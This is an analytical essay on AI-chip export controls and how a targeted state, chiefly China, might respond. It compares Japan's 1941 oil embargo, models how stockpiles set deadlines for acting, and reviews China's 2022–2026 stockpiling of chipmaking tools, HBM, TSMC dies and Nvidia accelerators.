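The target could rush to train the best model it can on the chips it already has. This gains little in an ordinary race, because the leaders are training too, but during a pause a target a few months behind might pass laboratories that had stopped. The chief obstacle is compute. According to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, DeepSeek has already had to delay a model because it didn't have enough. A rushed run would also take chips away from the companies that use them to serve customers.

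A second possibility is a crash programme in chipmaking. China has had something close to one for over a decade. In 2014 its government set a target of meeting 70 per cent of the country's chip demand domestically by 2025, and in 2019 a target of 80 per cent by 2030. Pottinger cites estimates of $160 billion in subsidies earmarked by 2017 and about $150 billion more under preparation in December 2022. Both targets and the first round of subsidies predate the October 2022 controls, so the programme cannot be simply a response to them. Money has not been the main constraint either. Chinese firms made only 5.9 per cent of the chips used in China in 2020, against a goal of 40 per cent, and Pham and Scholten argue that no amount of capital can quickly replace decades of accumulated know-how. More spending could still get some factories built sooner, but the results would take years.

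The remaining option is coercion or force. China has already restricted exports of rare-earth metals and magnets in response to US technology controls. Force would most likely mean attacking or blockading Taiwan. In June 2022, a prominent Chinese economist said that if China faced sanctions like those on Russia, it should seize TSMC.

Several analysts reply that the plants would be worthless to whoever seized them. In *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, published by the think tank Defense Priorities, McCallion (2022) calls them "a hollow prize" because they need Dutch lithography machines, American tools and software, and Japanese chemicals, all of which suppliers could cut off after an invasion. McCallion also cites a US congressional commission, which found in 2021 that an uncontrolled shutdown would damage equipment that could take months or years to repair or replace.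 Pham and Scholten add that ASML and TSMC reportedly have a way to disable the most advanced machines remotely. They argue that oil was different because a conqueror could pump it, as Japan intended to do in 1941.

The objection is convincing against an attack meant to capture the plants, but it does not apply to one meant to stop production. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick mostly have the second kind in mind, in which China would try to slow American AI by cutting off the accelerators it depends on. Destroying the plants would do that as well as capturing them intact.

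Even so, the attack would only stop American companies' lead in compute from growing, because they would keep the accelerators they had already installed. McCallion cites a 2016 estimate by the research organisation RAND that a year of severe war would reduce China's GDP by 25 to 35 per cent and America's by 5 to 10 per cent. A government willing to accept such losses for Taiwan would probably do so for political reasons, with chips as an additional motive at most. Rushed training looks the most useful of the three kinds of action to a target during a pause, and a coalition that thought only about Taiwan could overlook it.

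### Whether waiting makes action harder

The argument that a government has limited time to act against Taiwan's chip plants depends on how quickly TSMC builds up production elsewhere. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in 2025 and has committed more than $100 billion to expanding there, but it still has to send the chips back to Taiwan for final assembly. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to achieve much independence from Taiwanese chipmaking before 2030. Stopping the Taiwanese plants would slow American AI considerably until then and less afterwards, so a government that wanted to slow it this way would have to act within a few years.

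China's economic leverage may also fade as other countries find new sources of rare earths. Copeland sees a precedent in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine had large undeveloped gas fields, and could one day have stopped buying Russian gas and begun selling its own to Europe. Copeland thinks the prospect of losing Russia's leverage added to President Putin's sense that it was "now or never", although fears about security and a wish to rebuild the Russian empire mattered more.

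The best reason to doubt that China's window is closing is that many other trends favour China. Its military is growing stronger relative to Taiwan's defenders, and its industry depends a little less on foreign suppliers each year. McCallion reasons that if economic losses can deter Beijing at all, it will probably wait until it is self-sufficient before seriously considering an invasion. He thinks the danger of a closing window comes from an American military build-up around Taiwan rather than from chips.

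Pottinger also thinks that dependence on foreign technology restrains China, as do Pham and Scholten, but they disagree about export controls. Pottinger wants tighter limits on chipmaking tools so that China has to keep importing chips. Pham and Scholten reply that broad controls push China to replace its foreign suppliers, which leaves it with less to lose from a war. Both arguments imply that the danger grows later, as dependence falls, and that a coalition that has already cut off all chips can no longer deter the target by threatening to do so.

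Monteiro and Debs' model suggests the opposite. In it, a rising state gets better terms as it grows stronger, so if war is not worthwhile for it now, war will not become worthwhile later. But the model leaves out the effect that worries Pham and Scholten, because the cost of war to the weaker state does not fall as that state becomes more self-sufficient.

So a Chinese leader would have to weigh a military and economic trend that favors waiting against a trend in AI that may favor acting soon. If transformative AI is a decade or more away, the military and economic trend is likely to matter more, and China does best to build chip factories and wait. If transformative AI arrives before 2030, the lead in AI could become permanent before the factories are ready. No analyst on either side offers direct evidence of which date Chinese leaders expect, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say that China's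 opaque politics make it hard to tell.

For the other two kinds of action, the answer depends on what the target already owns. It can postpone a training run on accelerators in its own data centres, because they will still work next year, but not a run on rented chips that it is about to lose. A crash programme in chipmaking is most urgent while foreign firms are still allowed to sell the tools, because the target may need many years to make its own.

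### What the pace of a cut-off can change

The coalition's timetable has little effect on how much the target's leaders expect from AI. They base their expectations on what they see AI do, and if the cut-off itself raises those expectations, it will do so whether it is sudden or gradual. The timetable also does not determine whether a blockade would slow American AI or whether captured plants could run without Dutch machines.

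The pace of tightening can affect how long the target expects the denial to last. Phased tightening gives the coalition points at which it can visibly stop or reverse. Pham and Scholten want controls to include expiry dates and clear conditions for removal, to signal restraint. But if every step tightens the controls, the target will reasonably expect the next one to do the same. If the tightening is abrupt and has no stated conditions, the target has even less to go on in judging when it might end.

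The pace of denial also affects whether domestic chips come too late. During a notice period, the target can buy accelerators, memory and chipmaking tools to cover part of the wait until its own factories can supply it. After an abrupt tightening, it has to get through the whole wait with what it already had.

Finally, the pace of denial affects which actions become harder, and when. An announced date gives the target a deadline for buying chipmaking tools and using rented compute. A cut-off without warning removes both options at once, so the target has no reason to hurry over them, though it can still train on chips it already owns or use force. The pace does not change the year in which Arizona can replace Taiwan as a source of chips. Advance notice shortens the target's wait for domestically made chips but also gives it a reason to act before the announced date. Which effect is stronger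 depends on how much the target can buy in time and how long that stock will last.

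## What a stockpile does to the deadline

A target warned of a cut-off can buy finished accelerators, their parts, or the machines that make the parts. These stocks run out in different ways, so they have different effects on how urgently leaders feel they must act.

### Three kinds of stock

Finished accelerators keep working until they break or are no longer worth the electricity they use, so the target's compute doesn't drop to zero all at once. The target falls behind as the coalition keeps adding newer accelerators.

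A stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or processor dies shrinks as factories build accelerators. Huawei's Ascend 910C takes eight stacks of HBM, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, so eight million stacks would last two years at half a million accelerators a year. China stockpiled 13 million stacks, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, which was enough for about 1.6 million accelerators. The target's leaders can calculate when such a stockpile will run out. They can also postpone that date by building fewer accelerators or by fitting some with ordinary memory, as Huawei has begun to do. When the stockpile runs out, the target's supply of accelerators stops growing, but it keeps those it has already built.

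Stored memory also loses some of its value. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia gets nearly three times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory in 2026, and expects nine times as much in 2028. Even a stockpile that never shrank would therefore support less and less compute relative to what Nvidia could get from the same amount of memory.

Chipmaking tools and their spare parts create new supply for as long as the tools work. To convert an ordinary memory line to HBM, a memory maker needs specialised equipment, mostly from Western suppliers (TechPowerUp, 2025). A target that buys this equipment during the notice period can use it to make memory in later years. If the new supply arrives before the stored memory runs out, the end date matters little. If it arrives afterwards, the target faces a shortage and then recovers, so a window that seemed to be closing for good may reopen.

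It is hard to predict how much new supply the tools will yield. AI Frontiers guessed that Chinese companies would make enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 accelerators comparable to Nvidia's H100. SemiAnalysis, as The Decoder reports, expected enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Huawei accelerators. The lower forecast looks closer, given Epoch AI's later estimate of about 240,000 Huawei chips with Chinese memory. CXMT plans to expand HBM3E production significantly in 2027, and two Chinese chip designers are reportedly testing the memory, according to the market research firm TrendForce. A Chinese leader who expects that expansion to happen has a reason to wait that stored memory alone would not provide.

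### Buffer or countdown

A stockpile works as a buffer if leaders expect it to last until relief arrives, whether through domestic supply, another seller or the end of the denial. If they expect it to run out first, it becomes a countdown.

The deadline for acting comes before the stock is empty if the action itself draws on the stock. Let S be the stock, u the amount the target uses each month beyond what it can replace, and R the amount it would need to carry out the action. The stock is empty after S/u months, but the last chance to act comes after

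**(S − R) / u months.**

Suppose the stock is 24 units, the target uses one unit a month, and the action would take 10. The stock is empty in month 24 and the last chance to act is in month 14. There are three cases:

- Relief is due in month 12. The target can wait for it, and if it fails to come there are still two months left in which to act. The stock is a buffer.
- Relief is due in month 18. The target can get through without a shortage, but only by giving up its chance to act four months before it learns whether relief will come. Leaders who distrust the promise of relief will treat the stock as a countdown.
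- Relief is due in month 30 or never. The stock is a countdown, and month 14 is the deadline.

Longer notice usually leads to a larger stockpile (S), which moves both dates back. This eases the pressure on leaders only if their last chance to act then comes after the expected relief. Otherwise they face the same choice some months later.

If the action does not draw on the stock, R is zero, and the target can act just as well after the stock runs out as before. The target may still suffer from the shortage, but any deadline for acting must come from something other than the shrinking stock, such as the rival's growing strength.

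The target's leaders must also be willing to accept the coalition's terms for relief. If the coalition offers to restore supply the next day but demands something the government would never give up, the deadline remains.

### What a year's notice buys

This formula does not fit accelerators well, because the target does not use them up. The important quantity is the size of the target's stock relative to the rival's. The numbers below are a hypothetical illustration.

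A target has 100 units of compute. Each year it imports 60, makes 15, and retires 15 per cent of what it had at the start of the year. Its rival has 500 units and doubles them every year.

If the coalition cuts off imports at once, the target keeps 85 of its 100 units each year and makes 15 more, so it still has 100 after one year and after two. If the coalition instead gives a year's notice and the target doubles its imports to 120, it has 85 + 15 + 120 = 220 units when the cut takes effect. A year later it has 0.85 × 220 + 15 = 202. The table gives these amounts, with the target's compute as a percentage of the rival's.

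| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Target, cut off at once | 100 (20%) | 100 (10%) | 100 (5%) |
| Target, a year's notice and doubled imports | 100 (20%) | 220 (22%) | 202 (10.1%) |
| Target, never cut off | 100 (20%) | 160 (16%) | 211 (10.6%) |

With notice, the target falls to about 10 per cent after two years instead of one. The extra imports roughly double the target's stock, but the rival's stock doubles every year, so the purchases delay the target's relative decline by about a year without stopping it.

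The last row helps separate the effect of denial from the effect of the rival's growth. Even a target that nobody cuts off loses half its relative position in two years, because its rival is growing so fast. By then, the target that had notice is almost level with the one that still has free access, so the coalition has gained very little. A larger gap appears only in the third year. If the rival doubles again, the target with notice has 4.7 per cent of the rival's compute and the target with free access has 6.4 per cent.

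Advance notice also changes when the target is strongest. The target peaks at 22 per cent on the day the cut takes effect, and knows it will lose more than half of that over the following year. This is the postponed drop in the preventive-war model, where the incentive to act becomes urgent only just before the drop.

The result depends heavily on the rival's growth, and a stockpile helps most when the rival is adding few accelerators of its own. If the rival grows by 50 per cent a year instead of doubling, it has 750 units after one year and 1,125 after two. The target that was cut off at once has 13.3 per cent and 8.9 per cent of the rival's compute, while the target with notice has 29.3 per cent and 18 per cent. At this growth rate, the same purchases delay the decline by about a year and a half.

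### Japan's oil before the freeze

In 1941 Japan's leaders watched a stock run down and argued about what to do, and many records of their meetings survive. Japan imported 90 per cent of its oil, and three-quarters or more of that came from the United States. The only other convenient source was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. Jeffrey Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, and Timothy Lehmann (2009), in *Keeping Friends Close and Enemies Closer*, describe the American steps, which began after Japan invaded China in 1937:

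- July 1938: a "moral" embargo on aircraft and related goods, which relied on companies to comply voluntarily.
- July 1939: notice that the United States would end its 1911 commercial treaty with Japan, which lapsed in January 1940.
- December 1939: a ban on plans, plants and technical information for making high-quality aviation fuel. American oil engineers left Japan.
- July 1940: a ban on high-octane aviation fuel, some lubricants, and certain grades of steel and scrap iron.
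- September 1940 to early 1941: bans on all scrap iron, then on iron ore, steel, copper and other metals, with new items almost every week.
- 26 July 1941: a freeze on Japanese assets in the United States, after Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina. Britain and the Netherlands followed.

Japan could still buy ordinary oil until the last step, but its purchases of American crude and fuel oil fell each year, from 21.2 million barrels in 1938 to 11.5 million in 1940. The gradual steps therefore did not set off a rush for American crude like the one assumed in the worked example.

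Japan did stockpile other things, and spent 660 million yen on critical materials from late 1940 onwards, according to *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference* (1941). Three days after the freeze, the Cabinet Planning Board, which Teiichi Suzuki headed and which managed Japan's war economy, admitted in *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941) that these special imports had fallen short. Japan had lacked the gold to pay for more, the ships to carry it, and the tanks and warehouses to store it. Advance notice of a cutoff helps a target only to the extent that it can pay for, transport and store extra supplies.

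Estimates of how long the oil would last varied, partly because they counted different stocks. In June 1941 an American naval attaché in Tokyo reported that Japan held between 6 and 10.8 million tons and used about 5 million tons of crude a year, according to *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024), on the naval history blog warshipsresearch. That was enough for 14 to 26 months. Record's estimate is 18 to 24 months of normal use, and less in a major campaign. The Cabinet Planning Board excluded the armed forces' own stocks and compared the rest with the needs of military operations. On that basis, Japan had enough crude for four to six months, heavy oil for six weeks and light oil for ten days. The board concluded that if the Western powers broke off trade, Japan would have to take these materials by force within those periods.

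### How the freeze became an embargo

The freeze required Japanese buyers to get one licence to export American goods and another to release the dollars to pay for them, without explicitly banning oil sales. President Roosevelt told a cabinet colleague that the freeze put a noose around Japan's neck and that he could "give it a jerk now and then". But no oil left the United States or the Dutch East Indies for Japan after 5 August. Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended to cut off the oil completely.

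*1941년 미국의 대일 자산 동결 조치에서 실질적 대일 금수 조치까지* (안, 2024), a Korean study of how the freeze became an embargo, identifies two widely accepted accounts. In both, Roosevelt wanted some oil to keep flowing. Irvine Anderson blames bureaucratic confusion for the stoppage, while Jonathan Utley blames Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state who ran the committee in charge of frozen funds and refused to release them. In *Bankrupting the Enemy*, Miller also holds Acheson chiefly responsible. The best evidence for this view is that Roosevelt said more than once, including two days after ordering the freeze, that a complete cut-off would drive Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies.

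Lehmann argues that the embargo was deliberate and that Roosevelt hid it behind paperwork. On the President's orders, his confidant Sumner Welles revoked the existing oil licences and then told officials not to act on new applications for a week or so. A hidden embargo would drain Japan's reserves while the United States armed, and delay the Japanese reaction that an open one would provoke. Lehmann also cites Churchill's report from August that Roosevelt would keep the economic measures in full force. But Roosevelt may have been thinking of the freeze as he had originally described it, so the report does not settle whether the embargo was deliberate.

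Lehmann also discusses two other historians, who propose different motives. Waldo Heinrichs thinks Roosevelt meant the embargo to deter Japan from attacking the Soviet Union, but Lehmann objects that Roosevelt waited until Japan had already chosen to move south. Scott Sagan thinks Roosevelt feared American public opinion too much to back down once the embargo had begun.

These accounts disagree mainly about July. By late August Roosevelt knew the oil had stopped, and he let the cutoff stand. Record offers several possible reasons, including that a reversal would have looked like a retreat, but considers the matter unclear.

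For Japan the difference hardly mattered. On 4 August a newspaper report, *No Oil for Japan*, was already describing a full embargo. If Roosevelt did intend to tighten the restrictions gradually, the officials who handled the licences made them abrupt within ten days, because they wanted to go further than he did. A coalition that plans to tighten controls in phases through export licences runs the same risk.

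Some American officials also misjudged how Japan would respond to an oil embargo. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, a State Department official wrote in a memorandum that Japan had become less likely to respond by promptly moving against the Dutch East Indies, because four years of war in China had drained it and it could now expect attack from every side. The official expected weakness to make Japan cautious, but a declining state may see its weakness as a reason to hurry.

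### What the leaders said about the reserve

Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, first used the oil figures to argue for peace. Louis Morton's *Japan's Decision for War* reports that after the freeze, Nagano told the Emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war, and doubted that Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time. He advised leaving the alliance with Germany and coming to terms with the United States. The shrinking reserve made a decision urgent without determining whether Japan would choose war or a settlement.

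By 6 September, when ministers and service chiefs met before the Emperor, Nagano was arguing the opposite. He warned in *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* (Nagano, 1941) that the oil was "being depleted day by day" and that American forces would be hard to oppose by the second half of 1942. If diplomacy failed, he argued, Japan had to strike without delay. He still asked his colleagues to avoid war if they could.

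Suzuki told the same conference that even with strict limits on civilian use, liquid fuel would run out by June or July 1942. He also estimated that if Japan captured the main points in the south within three or four months, some oil would begin to arrive after about six months. Counting back six months from June or July gives December 1941 or January 1942 as the last time Japan could start a war and expect new oil before the old ran out. This is the earlier deadline in the formula above. The calculation is rough, because war would burn oil faster than Suzuki's peacetime figure, while Nagano's estimate of the fleet's reserve would allow a later start.

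On 24 September Nagano and the army's chief of staff, General Sugiyama, asked for a decision by 15 October, citing the shortage of supplies, the weather and the time that deployment would take. Early in November the prime minister, General Tojo, told another conference that in two years there would be no oil for military use and ships would stop moving.

Oil was not Japan's only reason to act soon. In late October the government and the high command considered waiting until March 1942. The Liaison Conference's *Conclusions Reached After Study* (1941) found that waiting until March would be better for Japan diplomatically but would make an attack "absolutely impossible" militarily. It cited American aircraft, new airfields in the Philippines and Malaya, and some 4,000 extra troops a month, as well as the risk of having to fight the Soviet Union in the north by spring. The planners studied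 fuel and other supplies under a separate heading.

The Japanese navy also worried about falling behind the American navy over the longer term. Record reports that it projected its tonnage at 70 per cent of the American total in late 1941, 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. The projected decline resulted from an American shipbuilding law of July 1940, so Japan would have faced it even with full oil tanks.

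The reserve gave diplomacy more time. Japan negotiated for more than four months after the freeze, and its leaders let their deadline slip from early October to the end of November. But the countdown also made them suspicious of the talks. The Liaison Conference believed the Americans were prolonging negotiations until American forces were ready, and it was at least partly right. In August, Lehmann recounts, Roosevelt had told Churchill he hoped to gain about thirty days by negotiating.

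Diplomacy finally failed because the Americans wanted Japan to leave Indochina and China in return for lifting the oil embargo, and Tojo refused to give up the army's position in China. Japanese leaders also feared that if they gave way, Washington could use Japan's dependence on American oil to demand more. This is another case of the commitment problem, which a larger stock of oil would not have solved.

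### What the gradual and the sudden steps caused

The gradual steps came before Japan's turn to the south and probably contributed to it, because they gave Japan good reason to think the rest of its supply was at risk. Japan sought concessions from the Dutch East Indies, which refused. By December 1940 the army had ordered three divisions to train for the tropics, and in January 1941 Japanese pilots were photographing the Malayan coast while the government printed money for use in the territories it might occupy. By then Admiral Yamamoto had conceived the attack on Pearl Harbor. In July Japan occupied southern Indochina, which gave it bases within reach of Malaya and the Indies.

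The American steps were only part of the cause, though. Morton dates the southern programme from Germany's conquest of western Europe in 1940, which left the French and Dutch colonies with little protection. Japan had also been stockpiling since 1936, two years before the first American step listed. The gradual restrictions seem to have hastened plans that Japan already had some reason to make.

The asset freeze was a response to Japan's move into southern Indochina, so it cannot have caused that move, but it did turn Japan's preparations into a decision with a date. The freeze surprised the Japanese government, which had expected the occupation to go unpunished. By the middle of August the army and navy had agreed on their first offensive plan against a coalition of Western powers, and by 6 September they had a deadline.

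If Roosevelt had halved Japan's oil supply instead of cutting it off, Japan's reserve would have lasted about twice as long, and Japan would have had much less need to act by December 1941. The naval balance would still have been shifting against Japan, and the two governments would still have disagreed about China. Record blames the embargo for driving Japan towards preventive war, but he also thinks Japan's ambitions made war probably inevitable by the end of 1941. The sudden cut explains the timing of the war better than its cause. The case also doesn't show what a sudden cut would have done by itself, because Japan had already learned what to expect during three years of smaller steps.

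### Where oil and chips differ

Japan's navy needed its stored oil to fight for more, so each month of waiting reduced its ability to attack, and R in the formula was large. A blockade of Taiwan would use no HBM, so the target of chip denial could still mount one after its stockpile ran out. A rushed training run needs accelerators but does not consume them. A shrinking stock of chip components therefore sets a much weaker deadline for either action than shrinking oil stocks set for Japan's attack.

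Without fuel, Tojo's ships would have stayed in port, whereas a state that has used its last stack of HBM still has every accelerator it has built and falls behind gradually. This makes a countdown less frightening, but it could also make the target's position harder for both sides to judge, because there is no agreed point at which it has fallen too far behind.

Japan could also expect to capture a replacement supply, which an invader of Taiwan could hardly do. Together with the British and Dutch measures, the freeze destroyed between half and three-quarters of Japan's foreign trade. A state that loses only its AI chips loses much less and has less reason to take desperate risks, unless its leaders believe AI will decide everything else.

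Suzuki had predicted that Japan would collapse within two years under the blockade, but Okazaki and Okubo find that adaptation allowed it to fight on for more than three and a half years. Japan had conquered the south by then, so this does not prove Suzuki wrong about what would have happened if it had stayed at home. It is still a reason to distrust any deadline that assumes people will keep using a scarce material as they did before.

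Home production is the difference that matters most for the order in which to cut off supplies. The United States restricted the technology for making aviation fuel nineteen months before it cut off Japan's oil. Lehmann describes how Japanese refinery projects then stalled for lack of furnace tubes and hot-oil pumps, and how Japan's programme to make oil from coal failed. Germany met 60 per cent of its demand for liquid fuel with coal-to-oil plants, so the method could work for a country that had the equipment. One American official, Stanley Hornbeck, proposed letting Japan build costly aviation-fuel plants and then withholding the catalysts, without which the plants would be nearly useless.

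China is in a better position than Japan was in 1941. It bought chipmaking tools for years before the United States restricted them, so its leaders can expect some new supply of chips, even if those chips arrive late and are of poor quality. A coalition that restricted tools and spare parts first and chips last would put its target closer to Japan's position, with a shrinking stock and little new supply to replace it.

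## What China bought, and declined to buy, from 2022 to 2026

Before 1941 Japan lacked the gold, ships and storage tanks to stockpile as much as it wanted. Chinese companies had money and willing sellers, and between 2022 and early 2025 they stockpiled at every stage of the chip supply chain. But in 2026, when the United States was ready to sell China a powerful accelerator, the Chinese government kept most of those chips out. The purchases help estimate how long a stockpile can hold off a shortage, and the refusals are rare evidence of how urgent Chinese leaders think the matter is.

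### Chipmaking tools

The evidence on tools is fairly solid, because much of it comes from Chinese customs records. *Slaying Self-Reliance*, a December 2024 analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, found that the average price of the chip-printing machines China imported more than tripled between early 2022 and early 2024. ASML's average worldwide price, excluding extreme ultraviolet machines, rose only about 20 per cent over the same two years, so inflation explains little of the increase. Chinese factories were buying more advanced machines, especially in Shanghai, where SMIC has its best production lines, and in Shenzhen, where Huawei was building a network of partner factories.

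The shift peaked in the second half of 2023, when the Netherlands and Japan added their restrictions to the American ones, and levelled off in 2024. This timing is consistent with a rush to buy before a deadline, but average prices don't show how many machines factories bought beyond their immediate needs. Foreign toolmakers attributed their record sales in China to new factories for older kinds of chips. Rhodium Group accepts that this partly explains the sales, since China was about to add more capacity for such chips than the rest of the world combined.

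Two companies seem to have bought on an exceptional scale. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They also report that the memory maker CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected Washington to put it on a trade blacklist. The December 2024 rule left CXMT off the list, and it was still off in September 2025, so the coalition had provoked a stockpile without getting the restriction CXMT expected.

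SMIC's growth gives a rough idea of how long the stockpiled tools delayed the effect of the American restrictions. Patel and colleagues give what they call a conservative estimate, in which SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would be 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If that is right, capacity will still be growing five years after the first restrictions, although more slowly than SMIC once planned. Stockpiling explains only part of this growth, because the restrictions never covered some older ASML machines that can print 7-nanometre-class chips.

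The tools have helped most with products China already knew how to make. Downing describes 2026 as a record year for Chinese memory makers, even though none was producing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume.

### Memory from Samsung

In the first half of 2024, China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue, according to an anonymous source quoted in Dawn. Chinese demand was mostly for HBM2E, which was two generations behind the most advanced HBM. Samsung was the natural supplier because American AI companies had already booked the other makers' output and Micron had stopped selling HBM to China the year before. The buyers ranged from Tencent to satellite manufacturers, and the sources said it was hard to estimate how much HBM these buyers had stockpiled.

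A year later, Patel and colleagues estimated that Samsung had directly supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks that China acquired, including 7 million in the four weeks of December 2024 between the announcement of the HBM restriction and the compliance deadline. Those 7 million stacks would be enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than the total number of Ascends they expected Huawei to make in 2025. By their estimate, more than half of the stockpile arrived after the United States had announced the restriction.

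The figure is only one firm's estimate, and the analysis argues for tighter controls, which a dramatic surge would support. Elsewhere the analysis dates the surge to the whole quarter rather than to December. HBM also takes months to make, so Samsung must have had most of the 7 million stacks finished or in production when the announcement came. The earlier press reports would then have given Samsung and its customers time to prepare, and the grace period would have let them complete the deliveries.

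In the days after the announcement, Rhodium Group predicted "a furious rush" to buy during the month-long grace period, and added that stockpiling could only be a short-term fix. Some HBM has also entered China in violation of the rules since the deadline, but nobody has measured the quantity well.

### Dies from TSMC

Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend processor dies made by TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues. American rules had forbidden TSMC to make chips for Huawei since 2020, so Huawei built up this stock because enforcement failed, not because a notice period gave it time to buy. TechInsights' teardowns confirm that TSMC made the dies, but not how many Huawei obtained.

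Each 910C joins two of these dies, so 2.9 million dies would make at most 1.45 million accelerators. The HBM stock was enough for about 1.6 million. Huawei needed both dies and HBM, and the two stocks were fairly well matched.

Chinese suppliers were better placed to replace the stockpiled TSMC dies than the stockpiled HBM. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the dies to run out within nine months, but they also expected SMIC to have enough capacity to take over by the end of 2025. The shortages that Chinese chipmakers complained of in 2026 were in memory, which suggests that SMIC did take over. The die stock therefore lasted until domestic supply arrived, whereas the HBM stock was going to run out before CXMT was ready.

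### Nvidia's accelerators

Most estimates put Nvidia's sales to China in 2024 at around a million chips, according to Rhodium Group. That is about twice as many accelerators as Huawei made. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter that ended on 27 April, all made before the US government imposed the licence requirement on 9 April. It also took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and supplies that no longer had a market. A longer extract from the statement, reproduced by TipRanks, adds that Nvidia could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s.

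Early buying appears to have delayed the effects of the H20 requirement by weeks, whereas the HBM stock had delayed a shortage by a year or more. Fortune (2025) puts Nvidia's sales to all customers billed in China at $3.7 billion for one quarter in mid-2024. At that pace, sales in the roughly ten weeks before 9 April would have been about $2.9 billion. The extra $1.7 billion equals about six weeks of purchases at the earlier rate. This comparison is crude, because billing addresses are a poor guide to where chips end up and Chinese demand for AI was growing anyway. Chinese buyers gained more from the US government's change of policy in July than from anything they had bought in advance.

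### How long the stocks lasted

Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them the older 910B. They projected 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 of the 910C, and expected a fall in 2026. They thought Huawei could not make even a million accelerators without more foreign HBM, and that Chinese memory alone would be enough for at most 300,000.

Huawei does not publish its output, so the forecast can only be compared with other estimates. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 is far above the forecast, but only about 750,000 of those would have HBM, slightly fewer than the total projected for 2025. About 240,000 of the chips with HBM would use Chinese HBM. The other 510,000 or so would depend on foreign HBM, which Patel and colleagues had expected to run out by the end of 2025. They seem to have been right that HBM would limit production,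 but the foreign supply seems to have lasted longer than they expected.

A simple calculation supports a later date. Even if every Ascend shipped in 2024 and 2025 had used eight HBM stacks, Huawei would have consumed about 10.5 million of the 13 million. That would leave enough for some 300,000 more 910Cs, although other Chinese chip designers were drawing on the same supply.

By the summer of 2026 the shortage was clear. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that customers could no longer get the 910C. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported that the price of a 910C board had risen from about 90,000 yuan in January to more than 110,000 in September, and that of the Ascend 950PR from about 60,000 to more than 80,000. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, had raised the indicated price of its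 next chip by 20 to 30 per cent in two months. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller rival, was supplying ByteDance with accelerators it had set aside for its own use. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, reports that by November Huawei had asked some customers to find their own memory. A broker in Shenzhen put the price of one unit of HBM3E at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier.

The American rule did not cause all of the rise in HBM prices, since HBM was in short supply everywhere in 2026. But Reuters also reports that Chinese chipmakers were typically paying several times as much for it as buyers elsewhere. That gap is a better sign of the rule's effect than the price rise.

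| Stock | Quantity | Quality of the evidence | Effect on the shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | No count; average import price of printing machines more than tripled | Customs records, which do not separate stockpiling from ordinary growth | Softened it for four years so far |
| TSMC dies | More than 2.9 million | One firm's estimate; teardowns confirm the origin | Put it off until SMIC could replace them, about two years |
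| HBM | 13 million stacks | One firm's estimate; anonymous buyers and sellers confirm the rush | Put off the worst of it by one to two years |
| H20 accelerators | $4.6 billion in about ten weeks | Nvidia's own accounts | Put it off by about six weeks |

The last row understates what the H20s were worth, because they are still running. The six weeks refer only to how long the extra purchases made up for the lost deliveries.

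### The chips in Hong Kong

By around the end of 2025, Beijing was restricting China's purchases from Nvidia. In December 2024, Rhodium Group had judged that China did not have "the luxury" of doing so if it wanted to keep pace with the United States in AI.

President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in December 2025, in return for a quarter of the price of each sale. By May the United States had licensed about ten Chinese firms to buy it, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. But each purchase also needs approval from China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, and for months hardly any chips got through. Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of American export controls, told Congress so in July (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang,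 told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

Beijing then relaxed its restrictions slightly. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which cites a Financial Times report. The American licences allowed each company up to 100,000. Chinese regulators wanted most of those kept off the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

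In November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. By then several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, but Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports. Sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

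It is unclear who owns the chips in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers, so this count probably overlaps with the Hong Kong one. Nvidia does not seem to expect to sell them soon. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing, reports that Nvidia's outlook for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre accelerators in China.

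The exact numbers come from anonymous sources, and the server price comes from a single person. But several news organisations, using different sources, agree that Beijing was restricting imports of chips that Washington had agreed to sell, and Kessler's testimony is consistent with their reports.

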